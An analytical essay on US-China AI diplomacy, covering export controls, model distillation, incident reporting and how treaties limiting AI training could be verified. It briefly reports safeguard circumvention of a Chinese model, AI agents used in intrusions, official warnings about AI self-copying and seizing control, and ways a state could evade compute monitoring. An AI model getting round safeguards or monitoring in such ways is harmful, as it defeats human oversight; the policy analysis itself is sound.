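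China might also be using the talks to gain time while it builds its own chip industry. This works only if Washington delays new controls to protect the talks. The November rule is evidence that Washington is not doing so. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue, helped write the rule, and the Commerce Department released it just before a summit. This is also a reason to worry less that the talks will lead Washington to relax its controls, at least under this administration.

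In April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models through "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". To distill a model, a company sends it a very large number of questions, collects the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't need to steal the original model's weights, and it spends much less than the original developer did. The office also said that the copiers deliberately remove the original's safety protections.

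If that is accurate, it is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because abilities that an American company released with safeguards would reappear without them. The newspaper noted that the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. Outsiders find it hard to judge how much distillation contributed to a given Chinese model, because most of the evidence is in American companies' records of who used their services. In those records, a customer who asks a million questions for a legitimate product can look much like one who is copying the model.

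### Bessent's claims about Chinese AI

On November 20, Bessent said that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models, that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, and that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. These claims are relevant to how much there is to negotiate.

He gave no example of an attack in the remarks reported by The Straits Times. The claim is plausible because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a criminal can run one privately and remove its safeguards. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a department that restricts China's access to chips, and both sets of models are now old, but the gap was very large.

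Some of the best-documented attacks have nevertheless involved American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health service were OpenAI's. Bessent's list had only Chinese models, but a fair account of dangerous AI would have to include models from both countries.

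The two claims about chips are harder to reconcile. Companies that are years behind and short of computing power should want all the H200s they can get. Bessent attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which suggests that they reflect policy more than lack of need. The November rule also supports this reading, since there would be little reason to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad if they did not want them.

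A country that is years behind in chips can be less far behind in AI, because its companies can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them or training more efficiently. McGuire, who favours strict controls, told a panel that China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, both governments have more to lose from disclosure than Bessent's description implies.

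### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

Sheehan said people in Washington look at China's stated focus on practical uses of AI and ask, "is that a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere?" Many there believe so strongly in AGI that they cannot imagine China ignoring it. Most insiders the Los Angeles Times consulted, however, thought China's guidance to its companies reflected its real aims.

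Official Chinese documents treat loss of control as a danger. The first version of the TC260 safety framework, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Four months earlier, at the Geneva meeting, Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed the subject as theoretical. Global Times (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

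After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, made more detailed suggestions for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It suggested that the two governments settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to. This request for obligations from a state media account is surprising, because critics say that a dialogue without them suits Beijing.

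These texts show that Chinese officials are allowed to discuss loss of control openly and that the idea has support near the top. They do not show that the government would make a Chinese company delay a model because of that risk, since a social media account does not make policy and a technical committee can list a danger that no minister has thought about. The same caution applies to the United States, whose president calls the technology "almost completely good" while his officials negotiate about its risks.

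China's leader has himself raised the problem of runaway AI, so the United States can't easily justify refusing to discuss it by saying that China denies it exists.

### Trade talks with AI attached

Linkage means that progress on one subject depends on another. Sometimes a government creates it on purpose, for example by refusing to discuss AI until it gets chips. The AI dialogue is also linked to trade simply because the same officials run both negotiations. According to VOA, three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters in mid-November that the incident mechanism was not yet working and that the governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. If Bessent and He Lifeng stopped speaking because of a tariff dispute, the governments would also lose their main channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

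The events of November 2026 show how closely the subjects ran together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 10 | Bessent says the two countries expect to exchange testing methods for AI |
| November 13 | The new US-China Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video |
| November 15 | Washington and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| November 16 | The Commerce Department releases the chip rule |
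| November 17 | China threatens countermeasures |
| November 19 | The chip rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* said the dispute might affect the AI dialogue and overshadow the summit. Beijing threatened retaliation but still went ahead with the meeting, where Xi asked for more communication about AI risks. It could have responded as it did in 2022, when it cancelled military talks over a visit to Taiwan.

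The trade truce is one explanation for the two governments' willingness to discuss AI. Both had agreed to hold down tariffs until January 10, 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump planned to ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that an early success could build trust. As long as Beijing wants lower tariffs and Trump wants to sell soybeans, neither has much reason to refuse a few hours of discussion about AI.

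Linking AI talks to trade can also make an unequal deal possible. If a testing agreement would help China more than the United States, Beijing could compensate Washington by buying American goods or supplying rare earths, which a meeting of AI specialists could not offer. But negotiators may also start demanding concessions in return for warnings about dangerous AI, and a government may then withhold a warning until it gets a better offer.

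The truce has not yet faced a serious breakdown. If it lapses in January, or China carries out its threat over the chip rule, the AI talks could end for reasons unrelated to AI. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade specialist, told Global Times that the two countries had to manage their differences over the rule to keep relations from getting worse. As a precaution, the two governments could give the incident channel its own staff and promise to keep it open during trade disputes, as Russia kept its nuclear duty desk running after suspending the underlying treaty.

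### How much more can the relationship bear?

McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to hope to overtake it, so each sees AI as a race it could win or lose and is unwilling to give anything up. He still thinks the dialogue is worth having because it could help each government understand the risks.

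Others want more from the talks, though often only slightly more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. This avoids McGuire's problem because each government would act at home, and neither would have to limit itself in exchange for the other's promise. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones.

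In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay for the Chinese financial news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to next discuss the harder question of what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

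Abiri has the better argument about safety, because a notice that an agent has shut down a hospital comes too late for the patients, while a test before release might have prevented the accident. But McGuire has the better argument about politics. American companies may still decline to give their own government early access to a model, so Washington could hardly promise Beijing that all their models will pass a test. Nothing since September clearly contradicts McGuire. The governments have added Xi's general statement and Bessent's oral account of a military pledge, but two months is too short a time to conclude that they will go no further.

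The limit could also move. American politicians who fear AI differ on China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development, VOA reported. A pause would be much easier to defend if China accepted one too. But Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep chips from China. After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, Congress may press for both stricter AI rules and stricter chip controls. Beijing would welcome talks about AI rules but would probably resist the chip controls.

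### Does talking about safety give away capability?

Some work on safety also makes AI more powerful. Training a model with human ratings of its answers began partly as research on making AI do what people want, and it helped turn clumsy text predictors into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Similarly, tasks that test whether a model can hack a power station can also be used to train a model to do it.

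A government may refuse to share even when both countries would benefit, because it cares about who benefits more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sharing a test method would be worth 4 units to the United States and 6 to China. If the United States subtracts half of China's gain from its own, it is left with 1 and agrees. If it subtracts all of China's gain, it is left with −2 and refuses. China, subtracting all of the American gain from its own, would be left with 2 and want to go ahead. The country with more to teach will usually be more reluctant, even when both governments are acting in good faith.

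This objection covers some subjects and leaves others almost untouched, which is the starting point of Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judge a field of research by whether cooperation could:

- advance dangerous capabilities
- expose sensitive information
- give a rival opportunities to do harm.

On these criteria, they find that research on verification and shared protocols may suit rivals. A protocol here is an agreed procedure, such as the steps for running a test and reporting its result. Two laboratories can follow the same procedure without showing each other their models. Rivals also have another reason to work together on verification, because both are more likely to trust a method they helped build.

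*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to identify concerns they already share. It grades the overlap as strong or moderate in several areas, including concern about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, the importance of involving many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

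A subject is easier to raise when both governments' documents include it, but that overlap doesn't show what a frank discussion would disclose. Both governments want reliable systems, for example, but a detailed account of how a military system fails would be among the last things either would share. Documents can also use the same words to mean different things, as *anquan* shows. A good topic for an early meeting is one that both governments care about and can discuss usefully without revealing sensitive information.

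### Sorting the likely agenda

Bessent has named testing methods and human judgment as subjects for the dialogue, and people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that officials also planned to discuss misuse. Model security is a natural fourth subject, given the American accusations of copying. The table's entries are judgments about how each subject meets the criteria above.

| Subject | What a detailed discussion would reveal | Who would gain more | A safer place to start |
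|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | Dangerous abilities, and weaknesses in safeguards | Probably China | How to run a test and report the result |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Intelligence sources and unrepaired software flaws | Neither, by much | Methods that criminals have already used |
| Human control | How quickly each military can respond | Neither, by much | Definitions and invented scenarios |
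| Security of models | How companies protect their weights | Depends on the promise | Published security standards |

China would probably gain more from a full exchange of testing methods because American companies have stronger models and more experience of testing them. The Americans also have more to hide, including the classified test that defines a "covered frontier model". But they would gain from learning whether Chinese developers test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before release, since nobody can recall such a model afterwards. The two sides could compare when they test, who sees the results and what result would delay a release. They should keep the test questions secret, both because they are rivals and because developers who have seen a test can train a model to pass it, which makes the score much less meaningful.

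**Misuse by non-state groups.** The two governments' interests are closest on this subject, since neither wants a terrorist group to design a virus or a criminal gang to shut down banks. A government can warn of a criminal method it has already seen in use without telling criminals much they don't know. It should withhold details of a flaw until engineers have fixed it. Sharing information about suspects would be harder than sharing information about methods, because American officials would not want to help Beijing find people whom China calls terrorists or security threats because of their politics.

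**Human control.** The presidents could agree in Lima on the general principle of human control over nuclear weapons partly because stating it reveals almost nothing. More specific talks would be more useful. Officers from both sides could work through an invented case, such as a false missile warning from an AI system, and say at which points a person must decide. They could do this without disclosing real response times or naming a real weapon, and both countries would learn before a crisis whether their answers differ.

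**Security of models.** American companies want to stop others from stealing their weights or copying their models' answers, while Chinese companies already publish many of their weights. A Chinese promise against theft would therefore help the United States more than China, as the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking was meant to. A detailed account of American defences would help anyone trying to get past them. Still, both governments would be harmed if criminals stole a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. They could recommend the same published standards to their companies without explaining how any one company applies them.

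Human control and criminal misuse are the easiest subjects to begin with, followed by testing procedures. Discussing them would require little trust, because officials would be comparing definitions, scenarios and cases already known. Trust matters much more when one government asks the other to limit what its companies build, since a rival that cheats could gain the lead both are competing for.

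## Can promises about AI be verified?

The United States and China have made some promises about AI, but for most of them neither government can check whether the other is complying. They have not promised to limit what companies build, and such a promise would be worth little to either country if it could not tell whether the other's companies were obeying it. Researchers have designed many methods of checking, but nearly all of them would suit an agreement on such limits rather than the smaller promises the two governments have made.

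### Why AI is harder to check than a missile

During the Cold War, American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, which were large, took a long time to build and had no civilian use. An AI model is a file that an engineer can copy onto a drive, change with a little more training, or delete before an inspector arrives. An inspector who tests a model cannot be sure that the army will use the same one afterwards.

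AI chips are easier to find than AI models, but they have many uses. The same data center can be used to answer customers' questions and to plan air raids. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, because states want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian benefits.

Testing the AI products that a company sells would not be enough to verify its promises either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that such tests provide no information about the models a state or company uses in private. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester and supply better-behaved answers.

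An inspector who wants to know more has to go inside the data centre. But the machines the inspector needs to examine may hold the weights of unreleased models, the methods used to train them, customers' private data and military work.

### When proof gives too much away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. But what the other side learns may also help it attack. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement.

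A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how an agreement can fail. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 unit and has a 20% chance of success in a given year, and the finished weapon would be worth 40. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. Keeping the agreement is worth 10, which the state loses if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if monitors discover the programme first. If monitors discover a share *t* of the unfinished programmes, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). This equals 7 when *t* is 0.625, so the state expects to gain from cheating if monitors discover less than 62.5% of unfinished programmes.

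If satellites would find only 30% of such programmes, the state must admit inspectors to make its promise believable. But if any inspection thorough enough to find 62.5% of them would also show the other side where to bomb, the state will refuse, and no agreement is possible.

Suppose the weapon would be worth only 12. The expected gain falls to 0.2 × 12 − 1 = 1.4, while the expected loss is 2 even if the monitors never discover anything, so the state keeps its promise without any inspections. This second case matters more for the promises that Washington and Beijing have made so far.

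Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The cases show that the problem was real in some very large arms races, but not that it was always the main obstacle, since the theory depends on what policymakers believed at the time, and they had other reasons to distrust each other.

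The trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst when inspectors would have to check places that hold other secrets. For example, a ban on producing nuclear material needs inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on assembling warheads could require them at many military bases. A limit on training very large AI models is more like the ban on nuclear material, while a rule about how an army uses a model is more like the ban on warheads.

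### The four promises

The two governments' promises differ in what outsiders could see and in what a cheat would gain. The entries below are judgments.

| Promise | What would break it | Could an outsider see it? | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A system that can launch without a person's decision | Almost certainly not | Very little |
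| Human involvement in major military actions | Forces that attack without a person deciding | Rarely, and not with certainty | Speed, which could matter a great deal in a war |
| Notice of serious incidents | Silence about an incident the government knows of | Sometimes, after the event | Less embarrassment, and secrecy about a software flaw |
| Exchange of testing practice | Withholding or falsifying the useful parts | Partly, by trying out what arrives | The other side's methods for nothing |

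A machine that could launch nuclear weapons would be deep inside the command system. Neither country would show that system to an inspector, because anyone who understood it might learn how to disable it. But neither country has much reason to cheat. A government that let a machine decide whether to launch would risk its own destruction over a false alarm. An automatic launcher could guarantee retaliation after an attack killed the country's leaders, but it would deter only enemies who knew about it, so building one in secret makes little sense. The Lima promise therefore resembles the weapon worth 12, and both governments would probably act the same way without it.

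The military promise that Bessent described is the weakest of the four. A drone looks the same whether or not it waits for an operator's approval, and the difference may be a setting that a technician can change in the field. Investigators might notice that a unit had struck faster than people could choose targets, but an officer might have approved a list of targets the day before. The temptation to break the promise is also strong, because when jamming cuts the radio link, only a drone that doesn't need approval can still attack.

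*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by how well states could check them. Rules on AI weapons rank lowest. The report calls their verifiability "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. Bessent's narrowest version of the promise covers only the launch of a major operation. States have less temptation to break that version, but violations are no easier to detect.

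A government would break the promise to report incidents if it knew of one and kept quiet. The incident may well become public, because the victim finds the intruder or a newspaper reports it, but outsiders will find it harder to learn when the government knew. If Washington said a company had told it late, Beijing could hardly prove otherwise. Without an agreed threshold, Washington could also say the incident was too small to report.

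Beijing can check a promise to report AI incidents better than Washington can. American companies and newspapers have published several embarrassing incidents, while Chinese authorities can keep a Chinese incident out of the press. But even a secretive government has some reason to report, because a hidden incident that surfaces later would discredit its next message.

Harack and colleagues say states can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. A laboratory that receives a testing method can try it on its own models to see whether the method finds the dangers it is meant to find, but the laboratory cannot tell what the sender left out. A government could send old tests in exchange for new ones, but the other side would probably notice after a few meetings and stop sending anything useful. If the two sides exchange methods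 in small steps, neither can lose much before that happens.

### A limit that satellites could help to check

Neither government has agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, but researchers on verification have studied this kind of rule most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses the amount of computing in a training run as a crude but physically measurable stand-in for danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a dangerous model directly.

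Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, delivers roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run at that limit would take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) of power, so 29,000 would draw about 29 MW. All of that power turns into heat. Data centres of 10 MW or more usually have cooling towers or large chiller plants, which would look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, but it gives a rough idea of what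 satellites can detect.

Four published proposals set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the choice of limit greatly affects whoever has to enforce it.

| Limit (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | What a satellite would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | An ordinary commercial building |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
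| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | A recognisable data centre, unless the owner disguises it |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | A huge site that would be very difficult to hide |

A patient cheat could get around the 10^26 limit. Training for 300 days instead of 100 would require about 9,600 chips, which draw just under 10 MW. The cheat could also divide the work among ten sites of 3 MW each, if it could train a model across distant buildings without losing much efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume this will become possible, so that their proposals still work if it does.

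Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halved three times, 3,600 chips could do in 100 days what had taken 29,000 chips, and a treaty that kept the old limit would no longer prevent much.

Even a large data centre might go undetected if a government deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. A government might put a site underground or even underwater. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether underwater data centres could be built on the scale that frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build data centres under the sea, so hiring one would create witnesses.

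Detecting a data centre also does not prove a violation. Satellite images can show that a building probably holds 29,000 chips, but those chips may be running a chatbot for customers.

A model that advises a military commander may need only one server with eight chips. Those chips would take nearly a thousand years to complete the banned training run, but they could run a finished model that recommends targets, and no satellite would find them. Outsiders therefore have almost no chance of checking the human role in decisions, which the two presidents have discussed. They have some chance of checking the training limit, but nobody has accepted it.

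### How the proposed checks would work

Most proposals begin with a declaration. Each country lists its large AI data centres and reports, confidentially, what they are doing. Checkers then have to answer four questions, according to Baker and colleagues:

- Did each site do the work that its owner declared?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the site do any other work as well?
- Are there large sites that nobody declared?

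A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. The methods below differ in the questions they can be used to answer and in how much access they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by access. More access usually makes the trade-off between proof and secrecy worse.

Under chip accounting, inspectors record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and later visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are where their owners say. A secret factory for frontier chips is unlikely for now because few companies can make the necessary machines and parts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory.

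Chips that companies have already sold are the main gap. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced, enough for 34 of the banned training runs at once. China would also have to let inspectors count the chips its own factories make, which it would be very reluctant to do while the United States is trying to hold those factories back.

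**Inspection of data centres.** Inspectors count the machines, check the power supply and cables, and look for hidden rooms, ideally during construction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, is the usual model for such inspections, and Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines how far its tools apply to AI. Nuclear inspectors can take samples and find traces of uranium, but this has no obvious equivalent for AI because a deleted model leaves no physical residue.

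**Secure logging on chips.** Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record which code and data the chip used to produce a model, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A checker could then verify the signature to confirm that the record came from the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, could let a checker run a test on a secret model and see only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a small version of this with Anthropic.

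This would be the best way to establish what the chips did if their security held, but so far it often hasn't. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Many such flaws are permanent once a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American verifiers would also have to trust the security features in Huawei's chips, and Chinese verifiers those in Nvidia's.

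Sensors outside the chips measure the chips' power use, and checkers compare the readings with what the declared work should need. Trusted computers also repeat random pieces of the declared training to see whether they get the same result. Other devices could sit on the cables and sample the data passing between chips, although the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip.

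These methods have a margin of error that a cheat can exploit. If the readings at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5% (an invented figure), 5,000 chips could do secret work. They would need about 19 months to complete the banned training run. A cheat could also overstate how much computing its declared work needs and use the spare capacity for something else.

Interviews and whistleblowers could help verify promises about AI because large models need large teams. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. A programme could let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors privately and earn a reward for exposing a lie. This needs no new technology, but it fails if a government uses a small, loyal and closely watched team. Chinese engineers who told American officials about a secret project could expect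 to be charged with espionage. AI may also reduce the number of people who know enough to expose a violation.

**Intelligence.** Both countries already use satellites, intercepted messages and spies, which don't require the other side's permission. These methods are good at finding undeclared sites, but much worse at showing what thousands of chips are calculating. A government that publishes proof of the other side's cheating may lose the source of that proof, so it may stay silent or make an accusation that nobody else can check.

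Baker et al. and Harack et al. agree on much of this but differ on how soon they expect the technical methods to be useful.

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Simple; whistleblower programmes could start now, with uncertain results | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone |
| Logging on chips | Unsolved technical problems; current security features are probably open to attack | Some existing features are useful; new ones would take several years to spread |
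| Devices outside the chips | Can be added to existing chips, but a cheat could probably evade them without much more research | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install |
| Intelligence | Proven and possible without consent, but of uncertain effect | Good for checking that declarations are complete; poor at following computations |

The estimate of several months is for devices outside the chips, given a focused effort. Harack and colleagues expect a complete system for checking rules on data centres to take a few years of serious work. That seems optimistic, because a state that wants to cheat would use all its resources to attack the system, and nobody has yet tested one against such an opponent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reports would be.

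Neither timetable includes the time needed to get China and the United States to consent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first. They do not cover how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement.

The most ambitious proposals try to weaken the trade-off. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. A company would supply hashes, or short fingerprints, of its files and later bring the files to the site. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. If the tools worked, Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict many more agreements,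 because in their model a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military use. But both countries would have to trust every machine in the data centre, and neither has begun to build one.

Even a perfect system of this kind would do little to verify the existing promises. Baker and colleagues study only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which excludes both a model that recommends targets and runs on one server and an official's decision not to answer the phone.

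### Is a promise worth having if nobody can check it?

Sceptics think such promises do harm. An American planner who believed that Chinese weapons always waited for a person's approval might prepare for a slower attack than the one that came. They also think the promise would restrain the two sides unequally, because members of Congress, journalists and employees can expose a broken promise in the United States, while Chinese leaders face much less pressure of this kind.

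Writing about nuclear and other weapons, Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States defines it, because they want to change the international order that it protects. On this view, better inspections would not help much, because the two sides share no aim that an agreement could serve. But the argument goes too far when applied to accidents, which even hostile governments want to avoid.

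Sceptics have a strong example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. The weapons were useful to the Soviet military, the laboratories could pass for medical research, and other states had renounced such weapons. The first two conditions would also apply to a promise about military AI, since fast autonomous weapons are useful and their software is easy to disguise.

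Harack and colleagues say that declarations of intent cannot be verified but can still help to build norms. A norm can affect decisions inside a government even when foreigners cannot see it. Once a president has said that people must decide on nuclear use, an officer who wants an automatic option has to argue against the president, and engineers can treat human approval as a requirement when designing a new command system. The effect may be greater in China, whose military had made no such public pledge before Lima, but outsiders cannot see whether anything there has changed.

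Nuclear arms control also offers some precedent for moving from treaties to looser arrangements. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many strong supporters of binding arms control decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and practical cooperation could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster. But relations between Washington and Moscow were improving then. American and Chinese officials are trying something similar during a technological race, when each side has more reason to suspect that the other is hiding something.

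Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the right verification tools would let both countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other, and cites the role of verification in nuclear agreements. That is a good reason to fund verification research now, but it does not help a negotiator who has to decide this year whether to accept a promise about drones.

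The sceptics and the defenders are each right about some of the promises. A promise can safely go unchecked when cheating would gain little and the honest side gives up nothing by keeping its word. The nuclear promise meets both conditions, because each government would want a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons whatever the other did.

The military promise meets neither condition. A country that kept people involved in every attack could lose battles to one that did not, and it might discover the other's cheating only after the fighting had begun. Both militaries therefore have reason to prepare for the other to cheat, which may mean building the same fast systems themselves. The promise could still guide officers in peacetime, but neither government should base its defences on it.

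The promises on incidents and testing fall in between. Each government can watch how the other behaves over time and reduce its own cooperation if it gets nothing back. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking had a similar advantage, because private companies could count the break-ins. When behavior can be observed in this way, a promise does not need inspectors at the start.

Perfect proof is also too high a standard. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said of a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He still supported the treaty because he judged its layers of checks good enough. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk.

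The two militaries could make even the weakest promise slightly easier to check. Each could require its weapons systems to record who approved an attack and when, and to send a hash of the record to an office outside the unit's chain of command. The record would prove only that an officer had pressed a button to approve the attack, but after a disputed strike the government could release it and use the hash to show that nobody had altered it since the hash was sent.
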